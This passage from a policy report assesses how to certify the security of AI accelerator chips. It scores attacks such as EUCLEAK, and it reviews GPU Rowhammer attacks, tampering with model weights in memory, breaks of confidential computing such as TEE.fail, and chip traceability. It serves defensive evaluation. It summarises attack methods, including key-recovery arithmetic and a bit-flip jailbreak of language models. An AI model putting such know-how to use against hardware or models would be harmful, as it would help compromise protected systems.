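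| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples (finding only) | Public 0; under a confidentiality agreement 2; tightly controlled 5; never leave the developer 9 |

A few less common levels score higher. An attack that would take more than four months scores 6/10, but only if measurements justify that estimate. An attack that requires design knowledge held by only a few people scores 9 for finding it.

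An expert can invent an attack or implement a newly published one, while a proficient attacker can follow a procedure and adjust the settings. The equipment rating depends mainly on price. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. ENISA classes a high-end GPU card as standard equipment.

A high total is good for the vendor. A chip gets no rating if the total is 15 points or less. From 16 to 20 points, it resists attackers with "basic" potential, from 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", from 25 to 30 "moderate", and from 31 "high". AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding grade of attack testing in Common Criteria, requires resistance to "high" attackers, so a chip fails if any practical attack scores 30 or less. The next grade down requires at least 25 points.

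The European text follows the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which drew on the smart-card industry's experience. GlobalPlatform (2026) has borrowed the method and thresholds, and PSA Certified (2025) has borrowed the five basic factors to score other kinds of chip.

### A worked score

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, describes extracting a secret key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small USB device that people use to log in to websites. The key was inside a certified security chip from Infineon. To sign a message with hash *h*, the chip picks a new random number *k*, derives a public value *r* from it, and computes

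*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the secret key and *N* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for just one signature can rearrange this to get *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*. Infineon's software took a varying amount of time to compute *k*⁻¹, depending on *k*, and the variation was visible in the chip's electromagnetic signal. The software did disguise *k* by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was too short.

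A YubiKey never reveals its key, so Roche bought a Feitian smart card to practise on, which had a similar Infineon chip and let him load keys he had chosen. ENISA calls this a *sibling product*. It earns 2 points if it is on open sale but nobody knows that it can stand in for an open sample.

No official score for EUCLEAK appears to be public. The one below is an illustration.

| Factor | Finding | Repeating | Reason |
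| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 5 | 4 | Two years with long pauses, total working time unclear; then under an hour with the device and about 24 hours of analysis |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | The attack was new; whoever repeats it follows instructions |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | Public information |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | Fewer than 10 devices |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | A probe, oscilloscopes and a computer, about €40,000 in all |
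| Open samples | 2 | – | The practice card |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 25 together |

With a score of 25 points, the YubiKey's chip resists "moderate" attackers but fails AVA_VAN.5, the grade it had been certified at. Infineon's TPMs, which protect cryptographic keys in computers, were certified one grade lower, so they would barely pass with the same score.

Losing one point would make the TPMs fail too. Roche spent most of the 24 hours matching signals by hand and thinks software could cut the analysis to under an hour, which would take a point off the score for the time needed to repeat the attack and bring the total to 24. A vendor could argue for a higher score, on the grounds that finding the attack took experts in several fields (7 points, not 5) and that repeating it takes an expert (4, not 2) up to a month (6, not 4). The total would then be 31, and the chip would pass.

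Some evidence supports the vendor's side. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how a team at the security company NCC Group tried to repeat EUCLEAK in two weeks. The team made its own probe from thin coaxial cable, had trouble with oscillating amplifiers and a firmware bug in an oscilloscope, and captured the right signal, but ran out of time before recovering a key. However, the testers had to build much of their equipment and write their own analysis, and the scoring rules assume complete instructions. The lower score therefore seems closer to the rules. In a real evaluation, the laboratory would propose a score, the vendor could dispute it, and if they couldn't agree, the certification body would decide.

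An attack's score also falls with age. After a date that the certification body sets, the effort of inventing the attack no longer counts. If a similar chip were evaluated today, EUCLEAK could lose up to 10 points for time and expertise, and the 2 for the practice card, because the attack is now widely known. That could leave 13, too few for any rating.

Attack potential is more informative here than the severity scores in ordinary security advisories. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) rates the same flaw 4.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale. A buyer can't tell from that number whether the attack takes a day or a year, or what equipment it needs.

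### Laboratories, reviewers and bounties

An accredited laboratory follows a common method and has the equipment for physical attacks, but it depends on the vendor for its fee and stops testing after a few months. Its detailed report stays confidential, so a foreign buyer sees the certificate and a summary but not the attacks that failed.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, launched a different programme, S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), in 2023. Vendors again pay for the review, but they choose a company from an approved list and show it their source code. The reviewer publishes a short signed report that includes a hash of the firmware and any unresolved problems. A data-centre operator can compare this hash with the one in a device's attestation report to check whether the device is running the version that was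 reviewed. Common Criteria has no routine check like this. The published S.A.F.E. reports have mostly covered firmware for parts such as storage drives, and they don't provide an overall measure of how many flaws reviewers catch or miss.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a bug bounty called FETT (Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering) from July to October 2020. It put experimental processors with new hardware defences on cloud servers and paid outsiders who could break them. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. The design teams fixed four during the programme, and the researchers checked the repairs. That is about 1,300 hours per vulnerability, more than twice the three person-months a laboratory spends on a whole chip. But nobody could attach a probe or lower a voltage through a cloud connection, so FETT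 provides no evidence about physical attacks. A bounty also reveals little about which attacks participants tried without success.

Laboratories are hard to replace for physical tests of AI accelerators. Firmware changes too often for them to keep up, so S.A.F.E.-style reviews suit each release better. Bounties would suit attacks by cloud customers, since participants can already rent GPUs and would need no special equipment. Governments could also commission attacks on hardware used to check compliance with treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using companies, intelligence agencies or a NIST contest for this, and lists such red-teaming as work still to be done.

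### Flaws in certified chips

In 2017 researchers found that one of Infineon's software libraries generated weak RSA keys, a flaw now known as ROCA. According to Flaherty's *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*, it affected chips made as early as 2012 and the common key lengths of 1,024 and 2,048 bits. The library built its prime numbers to a pattern that made them quick to generate but left so few possibilities that an attacker could work out the private key from the public one without touching the chip. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. Infineon replied that Germany's BSI had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. This was a reasonable defence of Infineon, but it also means that the certification missed the flaw.

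The flaw behind EUCLEAK went unnoticed from 2010 to 2024, while the code containing it went through about 80 evaluations at the two highest grades of attack testing, by Roche's count, and nearly 30 smaller reviews of changes to certified products. A single laboratory, TÜViT, did all of the roughly 80 evaluations, so they were not independent. Once its evaluators had accepted the code, they probably had little reason to examine it again. Makers of passports and payment cards rely on the chip's certificate without repeating the tests, so one missed flaw can affect many products.

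Others made the same mistake as the evaluators. Roche points out that as late as 2020, researchers who studied this kind of leak wrote that they considered the algorithm safe in this use because nobody had published an attack on it. A laboratory that works from a catalogue of known attacks is likely to overlook the same weaknesses as whoever wrote the catalogue.

Roche told Infineon about the flaw on 19 April 2024 and published on 3 September. By late July Infineon had a working patch, which lengthened the random number that disguises *k*. It offered Roche a patched chip to check, but Roche declined because the patch would be hard to verify without the source code, which evaluators have. Earlier in July, the YubiKey's chip family had received a new certificate that excluded all the cryptographic libraries, including the one with the flaw.

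BSI later recertified three Infineon TPMs with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI also said that official German identity documents do not combine the affected chips and library, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. Yubico was already moving to its own library, which it shipped in May 2024, but owners cannot update older keys. Yubico considered the risk low and reportedly turned down individual customers who asked for replacements. Infineon's rival STMicroelectronics said that its certified products with side-channel protection use an algorithm that always takes the same time.

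The main defence is that an attacker needs the device, costly equipment and considerable skill. This is convincing for login keys, which Roche advises people to keep using. It is much less convincing for an AI chip, because the chip's owner is the suspected cheat and can easily afford a €40,000 bench to attack the attestation key.

These cases don't give a failure rate, because laboratories keep failed evaluations confidential and the public hears only about the flaws they miss. Still, outsiders keep finding serious flaws in certified chips. Besides ROCA and EUCLEAK, Roche mentions TPM-Fail, a timing attack on TPMs that other researchers published in 2020, and NinjaLab's own 2021 attack on the chip in Google's Titan login key. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate is decent evidence that a few months of expert work found no low-effort attack, but it cannot show that two years of work would also fail.

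### AI and the price of an attack

In the worked example, 16 of the 25 points come from time and expertise, and AI could reduce both. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in and that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, one of which took about five hours.

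This was a test of network intrusion, so it bears most clearly on the points for knowledge of the design. A chip earns up to 11 of those points if the attack needs files that the vendor keeps on a strict need-to-know basis. If a model can easily break into the vendor's network, those files are easier to obtain and the chip earns too many points.

Evidence is more mixed for targets closer to the chip. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on real, off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. The case studies involve a database, a browser and a mobile device, and none required probing a chip. Firmware review is therefore quickly getting cheaper, but AI's effect on physical attacks is still largely unknown.

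Suppose an AI system helped a proficient technician find the EUCLEAK attack in under a month, and automated the signal matching so that repeating the attack took less than a day. Finding and repeating it would then each earn 3 points for time and 2 for expertise. With the 9 unchanged points for equipment and the practice card, the total would be 19, and the rating would fall from "moderate" to "basic". Somebody would still have to open the device and position the probe, and most of the NCC team's trouble was with equipment for that kind of work.

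Such help would not stay with a few companies for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI cautions that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. Even if the gap were two years, open models could offer the same help while a five-year certificate was still valid.

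The scoring method can still work despite this, because a faster attack gets fewer points. The problem is the scores on existing certificates, which laboratories calculated for human experts working without AI tools. A standard for AI chips should require laboratories to date each score, name the AI tools their testers used, and rescore the chip at least once a year. It could also set a minimum score for equipment and samples alone, so that a chip can't pass mainly because attacking it used to require a lot of time and a rare specialist.

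Testers can use the same models. With AI, three person-months of work should cover much more firmware than it did in 2010. A model with access to Infineon's source code might well have flagged a routine whose running time depended on a secret.

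## What attacks on AI accelerators have shown

Some published attacks on AI hardware need no special equipment, because the attacker is a customer running an ordinary program on a rented or shared GPU. Extracting a key from a YubiKey, by comparison, took a probe. Other attacks on AI hardware require someone to open the server. All the attacks below are research demonstrations, and none depends on a malicious circuit.

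### Bit flips in GPU memory

A memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a cell. If a program reads one row of cells often enough in a short time, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. It lets a program change data it has no permission to access.

The University of Toronto experiment mentioned earlier was the first to do this on a separate graphics card. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker needed only normal user access to a GPU shared with the victim, but the card's error correction had to be off. The team searched four memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip.

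The team tested each bit flip with 50 attempts on each of five image-recognition models, which took about half an hour per model, and reported the worst result. The damage depends on which bit flips. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, and changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculation. Two of the four flips hit this bit and cut accuracy from 80% to below 0.5% (0.1% in SecurityWeek's account). The other two changed less significant digits and did almost no harm.

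*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025), which the Toronto researchers co-wrote, describes jailbreaking language models with at most 25 targeted bit flips. Users could easily miss a change like that, whereas a collapse in accuracy is easy to notice.

The team told NVIDIA about GPUHammer in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and in July urged customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC) (The Hacker News, 2025). With ECC on, these cards appear to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which lets them correct one wrong bit in the group and detect two. Three wrong bits can cause the code to "correct" the data to a wrong value without raising an error. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000, and slows the GPU by up to 10%. Data-centre GPUs with stacked memory avoid most of this overhead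 because they have dedicated space for the check bits.

Four more attacks followed in 2026. The table compares their results on the A6000, using the flip counts that Lin and colleagues collected. The IOMMU is a circuit in the host computer that limits which parts of the computer's memory an attached device can reach.

| Attack | Bit flips per GB, ECC off | Most serious result |
| --- | --- | --- |
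| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image-recognition models |
| GeForge | 18 | Took control of the host computer, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Took control of the host, even with ECC on |

ECC stopped the first four attacks. GPUThor causes so many bit flips that some fall too close together for ECC to repair. The researchers tried it on four workstation cards, but three were rented from a provider that didn't let them switch ECC on, so they could test it against ECC only on their own A6000. There they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one crashed the GPU. If recovery takes 20 minutes, which is realistic for a cloud server, the machine would be down for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours the card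 had also flagged itself as defective, which would qualify it for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy.

With ECC on, taking control of the host required four days of preparation on the card and then less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported this result for all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

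The team told NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA issued new guidance in August. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring for unusual errors, and using data-centre products where customers need more assurance. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem. NVIDIA expects the IOMMU to block the takeover of the host or substantially limit it, and the experiment supports the weaker claim. The team found 27 errors on its A6000 that an attacker could use, and an attacker needs only one. The team could exploit 26 of them only with the IOMMU off, but the last, a triple flip that ECC miscorrected, worked with the IOMMU on.

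Nobody in these studies flipped a bit on a flagship data-centre GPU. The Toronto team saw no flips on an A100 in 2025. In 2026 they saw none on an A30, which also has stacked memory, or on newer cards such as the L4 and L40. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the 2026 tests covered 1 GB of memory on each card, used an attack developed for an older generation, and did not include an H100 or a Blackwell. Lin and colleagues also point out that the A100 and its successors use ECC of the same basic strength, so a triple flip would get past that too if anyone could cause one.

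### Changing a model after the checks

A bit flip can alter a model even if the model passed every check when the operator loaded it. An intruder who controls the server's firmware, or another component with access to memory, can make the same kind of change more precisely and without Rowhammer.

Eclypsium, a company that sells security products for firmware and hardware, demonstrated this with NVIDIA in October 2026. Its report, *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, describes an "integrity gap", as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). An operator normally checks a model's file before loading it. The weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and other working data then sit in host or GPU memory, where a sufficiently privileged component can change them while the earlier check still shows a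 pass.

In one demonstration, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The Taiwanese news article *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that Eclypsium says such an attack takes under a minute and thinks other makers' hardware is also vulnerable. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them.

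Both companies have a commercial interest in this work. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as evidence that such a compromise can escape traditional security controls, and Eclypsium sells an alternative to those controls. Eclypsium also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA was launching a security platform at about the same time.

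The central finding is nonetheless hard to dispute, since a component that can write to memory can change a model stored there. Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the results, according to 何. The demonstrations are good evidence of what a compromise could do, but they assume the attacker already has control of such a component, so they don't show how easily an attacker could gain it on a well-run server.

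ECC does not protect against this attack, because when a privileged component writes a new value to memory in the normal way, the hardware calculates new check bits to match it.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data from the owner and administrators of the machine that processes it. On a server with recent NVIDIA GPUs, it works roughly as follows:

1. The main processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that stay inside the processor. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
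2. The GPU enters a protected mode, refuses access from the rest of the host, and exchanges only encrypted data with the protected virtual machine.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report.
4. The customer's key server checks both reports and only then releases the key that decrypts the model.

Some accelerators have no protected mode of their own. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describe a second approach for these, which bridges the processor's protected area to the accelerator. The accelerator's protection then depends even more heavily on the processor.

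NVIDIA reports a small slowdown, with inference running at up to 98% of its normal speed. This is a best case, so buyers should measure the slowdown on their own workloads.

Confidential computing, if it works as designed, should stop much of what Eclypsium demonstrated, because a compromised host would no longer have direct access to the model. It would not help if a component inside the protected area, such as the GPU's own firmware, were compromised. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers threats such as an administrator trying to read a customer's memory or copy the model's weights from disk. It excludes side channels, physical attacks and flaws in the customer's own inference code.

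### Opening the server

Excluding physical attacks matters because they have become cheap. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing creates. The attacker has to open the server and place a device between its processor and its DDR5 memory. The researchers built their device for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. On ENISA's scale, this changes the equipment from "specialised" to "standard" and lowers the attack's score by four points.

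The researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of both Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With a processor's attestation key, they could run an unprotected GPU workload and still pass NVIDIA's confidential computing checks without breaking the GPU's own security.

Weeks earlier, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had published Battering RAM, an attack on servers with the older DDR4 memory. Their device, which cost about $50, gave them access to memory protected by SGX, an earlier Intel technology, and let them defeat AMD's attestation. WireTap, another attack from the same period, extracted an SGX attestation key from a DDR4 server.

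AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack on its processors and announces no plan to fix it, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. SC Media reports that Intel does not intend to issue a fix either.

### Whether physical access should count

The makers have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. A commercial data centre has guards, cameras and locked racks, so a stranger would find it hard to open a server and fit a device unnoticed. Better protection would also reduce performance. Intel and AMD encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always looks the same, which lets an observer tell when a value recurs. Preventing this, and detecting when somebody puts old data back, takes extra memory and slows every access. The first version of SGX had such protections, but only for a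 region of around 128 MB, while a large language model can need hundreds of gigabytes.

Many customers want confidential computing because they do not trust the company running the server, but that company can open the server at any time. The technical documents exclude attacks by a technician with a memory probe, but a cloud customer who reads only that the service protects data "in use" could reasonably think it covers a dishonest technician.

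Guards also protect only the machines in their own building. Someone who wants to deceive a customer could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. A customer can limit this risk by accepting attestation reports only from a list of known machines in known places. The list would have to come from somebody the customer trusts, and it would not help if the operator had tampered with a listed machine.

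When a state inspects a rival's data centre, the rival owns the servers and employs the guards. The makers of today's attestation products do not claim to protect against an attacker with that much control. Attestation might still be useful in a treaty alongside other checks, but these attacks rule out using it alone on current servers.

AMD's position is defensible for a company that rents capacity from a cloud provider it broadly trusts, but the researchers' criticism is right for anyone who distrusts the hardware's owner. One certificate should not serve both groups. A certificate for confidential computing should state on its first page whether the evaluators assumed an attacker with physical access and, if so, how long that access lasted. Buyers may now have to look for this in a threat model or a technical paper.

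### Requirements for a standard

The case for requiring ECC on shared GPUs is strong. ECC stopped four of the five memory attacks, and with it on, GPUThor needed days of preparation for a takeover that otherwise took minutes. The requirement should include a signed report of whether ECC is on, since customers of the provider that rented cards to the Toronto team could not turn it on themselves. A host that runs untrusted programs on these cards should also have its IOMMU on. Operators should watch for sudden rises in corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

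Evaluators should run their own Rowhammer tests on the type of memory in the product. The A5000 had over three times as many flips per gigabyte as the A6000, though both are from the same generation, so a result from one card is a poor guide to another. Evaluators should also test several samples of each card and repeat the tests as attacks improve, because NVIDIA's advice to rely on ECC, which was sound in July 2025, was out of date by August 2026.

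TEE.fail shows that the target of evaluation for any accelerator that offers confidential computing should include the host's processor, its memory and the service that checks attestation reports. Even a flawless GPU gave no protection once the researchers had the processor's key, and a laboratory that tested only the accelerator would miss this weakness.

Eclypsium's work supports checking a model while it runs as well as when it loads. Such checks could be fairly quick, since an H100 can read all 80 GB of its memory in about a fortieth of a second, though hashing the contents would take longer. The check has to run somewhere that a compromised component cannot reach, or that component could falsify the result. Makers should have to demonstrate these checks on a real server before a standard requires them, because repeated checks might slow large models more than this estimate suggests.

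Requiring resistance to physical attack makes sense for chips that report to a foreign inspector and for cloud services that promise to keep the operator out. It should not be required of every AI chip, because a company that runs inference cards in its own locked data centre would be paying to protect them from itself. The Rowhammer results also don't justify withdrawing data-centre GPUs with stacked memory from use, because nobody in these studies managed to flip a bit in one.

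The attacks also provide no support for costly searches for hardware Trojans, because they relied only on ordinary flaws in genuine products. A perfect record of where an A6000 was made would not have prevented the bit flips, but an owner could use it to check which company's memory chips are on the card, and so whether a newly published attack is likely to affect it.

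## Recording where and how each chip was made

Finding out which company made the memory on a graphics card, or which plant made its processor, requires matching a number on the card to records at several factories. Being able to do this for an individual chip is called *traceability*. Most factories keep detailed records of their own work, but each uses its own formats and numbers, and few share them with outsiders.

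### One die from wafer to owner

The table follows one compute die of a data-centre GPU and gives the number or code that should connect each record to the next.

| Step | What the record should contain | Link to the next step | Common break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wafer | Plant, lot, wafer number and dates | Code inscribed on the wafer | The foundry keeps the data to itself |
| Wafer test | Result for each die | The die's x-y position, and often a number burned into the die | Machines count positions differently |
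| Packaging | Which dies and memory stacks went into which package | Code on the package | The packager records batches, not single dies |
| Final test | Pass, fail or speed grade | Package code or burned-in number | Someone resells a failed part |
| Board | Which packages are on it | Board serial number | The assembler scans only the box of parts |
| Server | Which boards are in it | Server serial number | A technician swaps a board without recording it |
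| Owner | Sales and transfers | Invoice or customs record | A reseller reports nothing, or lies |

Errors can enter a chip's record before anyone cuts the wafer. An uncut die usually has no number, so factories identify it by its position on the wafer, but test machines may use their own coordinates. Sun (2026) warns in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* that these probably don't match the standard coordinates that assembly tools use. On a wafer with nine rows of dies, for example, row 3 counted from the top is row 7 counted from the bottom. If nobody converts the number, the packager will look up the test result of a different die, and the software may report no error because both positions exist. SEMI planned to ballot a standard conversion method in August and September 2026.

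Packaging companies have thin profit margins and have been slow to install systems that track individual dies, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, which sells such systems, told the magazine that companies are now losing business because they don't have one.

Records that include test results can help buyers catch rejected parts that have been resold. Nitza Basoco, now at the test-equipment maker Teradyne, described how customers of a previous employer returned devices that had failed a test somewhere in the supply chain. Somebody had picked up the rejects and sold them. The parts were genuine, so they would have passed a check for counterfeit silicon, but a buyer who could look up each part's test result would have caught them immediately.

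The record is weakest after the first sale, because it then depends on whoever holds the chips. The smuggler in CNAS's account could have kept reporting that the 2,400 chips were in Malaysia.

### Serial numbers and silicon fingerprints

Designers often burn the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer into one-time programmable memory, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain* explains. This identifier stays with the die inside the package, and software can read it years later in a running server. But a counterfeiter who knows the identifier can program it into another chip.

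If serial numbers include wafer numbers, a competitor who bought enough chips could use them to estimate how many the maker produces. SEMI's *Single Device Traceability Task Force* therefore recommended an identifier that reveals nothing about the device, its lot or the size of the shipment. The manufacturer can burn a random number into each chip and keep a private table that links that number to the wafer.

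A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is harder to copy because it turns accidental differences between chips into a fingerprint. A common type uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most processors. Each SRAM cell has two halves that are meant to be identical, and when the power comes on, a tiny mismatch between them pushes the cell towards 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way each time, and the resulting pattern differs from chip to chip. A factory can first read the pattern at wafer test, according to Geert-Jan Schrijen of Intrinsic ID, which sells the technology.

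Engineers compare two readings by their *Hamming distance*, the number of positions where the bits differ. For example, 10110010 and 10100011 have a distance of 2. The *within-chip* distance, measured between two readings of the same chip, should be close to zero, although heat, age and electrical noise change a few bits. The *between-chip* distance, measured between readings of different chips, should be about half the number of bits, because unrelated patterns differ in about half their positions by chance.

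Suppose a fingerprint has 64 bits, each with a 10% chance of changing between readings. (These figures are illustrative.) A genuine chip will differ from its stored record by about 6 bits and a wrong chip by about 32, so a checker might accept any distance up to 16. Noise would then cause the checker to reject a genuine chip about once in 7,400 readings. The probability that a wrong chip passes is

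*P* = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 16)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 26,000, where C(64, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 64 positions.

A false-match rate of about 39 in a million may be acceptable if the chip comes with a serial number and the checker compares its fingerprint with only one record. But if the checker has no serial number and searches a million records, about 39 wrong ones will match. Longer fingerprints solve this problem. With 256 bits and a limit of 64 differing bits, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵.

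The calculation assumes that every bit is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a design flaw makes most cells more likely to produce a 1, different chips will have more similar bit patterns and false matches will be more common. A standard should therefore require both distances to be measured on chips from many wafers, at high and low temperatures.

Comparing raw fingerprints over a network would be unsafe, because an eavesdropper could record one and replay it. A chip can instead use its fingerprint to rebuild a secret key each time it starts. Since one wrong bit would ruin the key, the chip stores correction data to remove noise from the fingerprint. It can then prove its identity by signing a random number with the key, as in attestation.

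Other identifiers go on the outside of a chip. Aerocyonics makes a laser-written tag, and DUST Identity applies microscopic diamond particles in a random pattern. A customs officer or warehouse worker can check these without switching the chip on. They are less useful once the chip is under a heat sink in a closed server.

### Device certificates

A *device certificate* is a short file, signed by the manufacturer, that links a chip's key to its identity. It contains the chip's public key and usually a serial number, while the chip holds the matching private key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's key can use the certificate to check the chip's signature.

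IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for device identity, defines two kinds of certificate. The manufacturer installs an initial one, intended to last for the life of the device, and the owner can add local ones for its own network. Only the initial certificate is evidence of origin. Mike Borza of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that the standard is "foundational".

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a method from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, for making keys that also depend on the firmware. It works as follows:

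1. The chip contains a secret random number *U*, which only its permanent start-up code can read.
2. At power-up, this code computes a hash of the first piece of firmware and combines it with the secret: *C*₁ = *F*(*U*, hash of firmware 1). *F* is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from *C*₁ to *U*.
3. The code blocks access to *U* until the next restart, and passes *C*₁ to the firmware.
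4. That firmware repeats the step for the next piece: *C*₂ = *F*(*C*₁, hash of firmware 2).

The chip derives its signing keys from these values. If an intruder changes one bit of the first piece of firmware, *C*₁ and every later value will change, and the chip can no longer produce the signatures that a verifier expects. A legitimate update also changes the keys, so designers keep one identity key that doesn't depend on updatable firmware and use it to certify the new keys.

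Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced in 2022 for data-centre chips. It uses DICE, and all chipmakers can inspect the design and build it into their chips. To help protect against keys being copied during provisioning, an owner can burn additional random numbers into the chip after delivery. Someone who copied only the factory's secret could not derive the keys that depend on those numbers.

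A certificate is good evidence that the manufacturer once approved a particular key, but weaker evidence about the hardware, because TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated processors. It also doesn't cover parts that have no key of their own. If a packager fitted inferior memory stacks next to a genuine compute die, the die's certificate would still be valid.

### The SEMI standards

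SEMI has four standards that cover different parts of the record.

| Standard | What it specifies | Part of the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E142 | Data for mapping the positions of dies and parts | Assembly, packaging and test |
| T23 | Minimum requirements for a device identifier | Manufacture to final system |
| T25 | How to manage traceability information on a blockchain | After the chip factory |
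| T26 | The permanent transactions that companies record as goods change hands | Wafer supply to distribution |

The most basic standard is SEMI E142, *Specification for Substrate Mapping*, which defines the data that machines report, store and send about wafers, trays, and the frames and strips that hold dies during packaging. A factory that follows it can identify which package contains the die from a given position on a given wafer. According to SEMI, a 2020 revision added raw materials and some process conditions, so a packager can also record which batch of glue or solder it used.

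SEMI T23, *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019), extends the identifier to the finished system. It covers single chips and multi-chip packages, and allows either electronic numbers or printed codes. The task force behind it wanted a standard that customers could cite in purchase orders. A customer would then read the identifier on each device and reject any device whose identifier was unreadable or did not match the shipping information.

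The identifier carries no manufacturing data. If a multi-chip package fails, its designer sends the identifier to the packager, which returns its manufacturing report and the identifiers of the dies inside. The designer then asks each foundry directly, because the packager may not know what the dies do. Each request depends on a business relationship and a confidentiality agreement. This works well for a company like NVIDIA investigating a fault, but a data-centre owner or a foreign inspector has no such agreements and may get only the identifier.

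### What a ledger can and cannot prove

Two SEMI standards, T25 and T26, address this fragmentation with a shared record. T25 covers only the supply chain after the chip factory (SEMI, 2024). T26, the *Specification for Electronic Supply Chain Traceability Using Distributed Ledger Technology*, covers everyone from the wafer supplier to the distributor and lists compliance with export rules as one of its uses (SEMI, 2025).

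A *distributed ledger* is a list of entries that many participants keep copies of. Each group of entries contains a hash of the previous group, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it, and the altered copy no longer matches the others. A distributor therefore cannot secretly delete a delivery or change its date. If two customers register the same serial number in different countries, everyone with access can see that at least one of the entries is wrong.

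These safeguards don't ensure that the first entry is true. If a packager takes a die from an unknown source and records it as coming from TSMC's Arizona plant, the ledger will preserve the false statement. The hashes prove only that nobody has changed the statement since. A foundry that makes extra wafers can also leave them out of the ledger. NIST's draft framework, *Supply Chain Traceability* (2025), lists dependence on the integrity of individual contributors among its limitations.

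Comparing entries from different companies can catch some lies. Suppose a foundry reports 25 wafers with 60 dies each, for a total of 1,500. The test house passes 1,100 of them, and each finished package needs two, so the packager should produce at most 550 packages. If it ships 560, 20 dies came from somewhere else.

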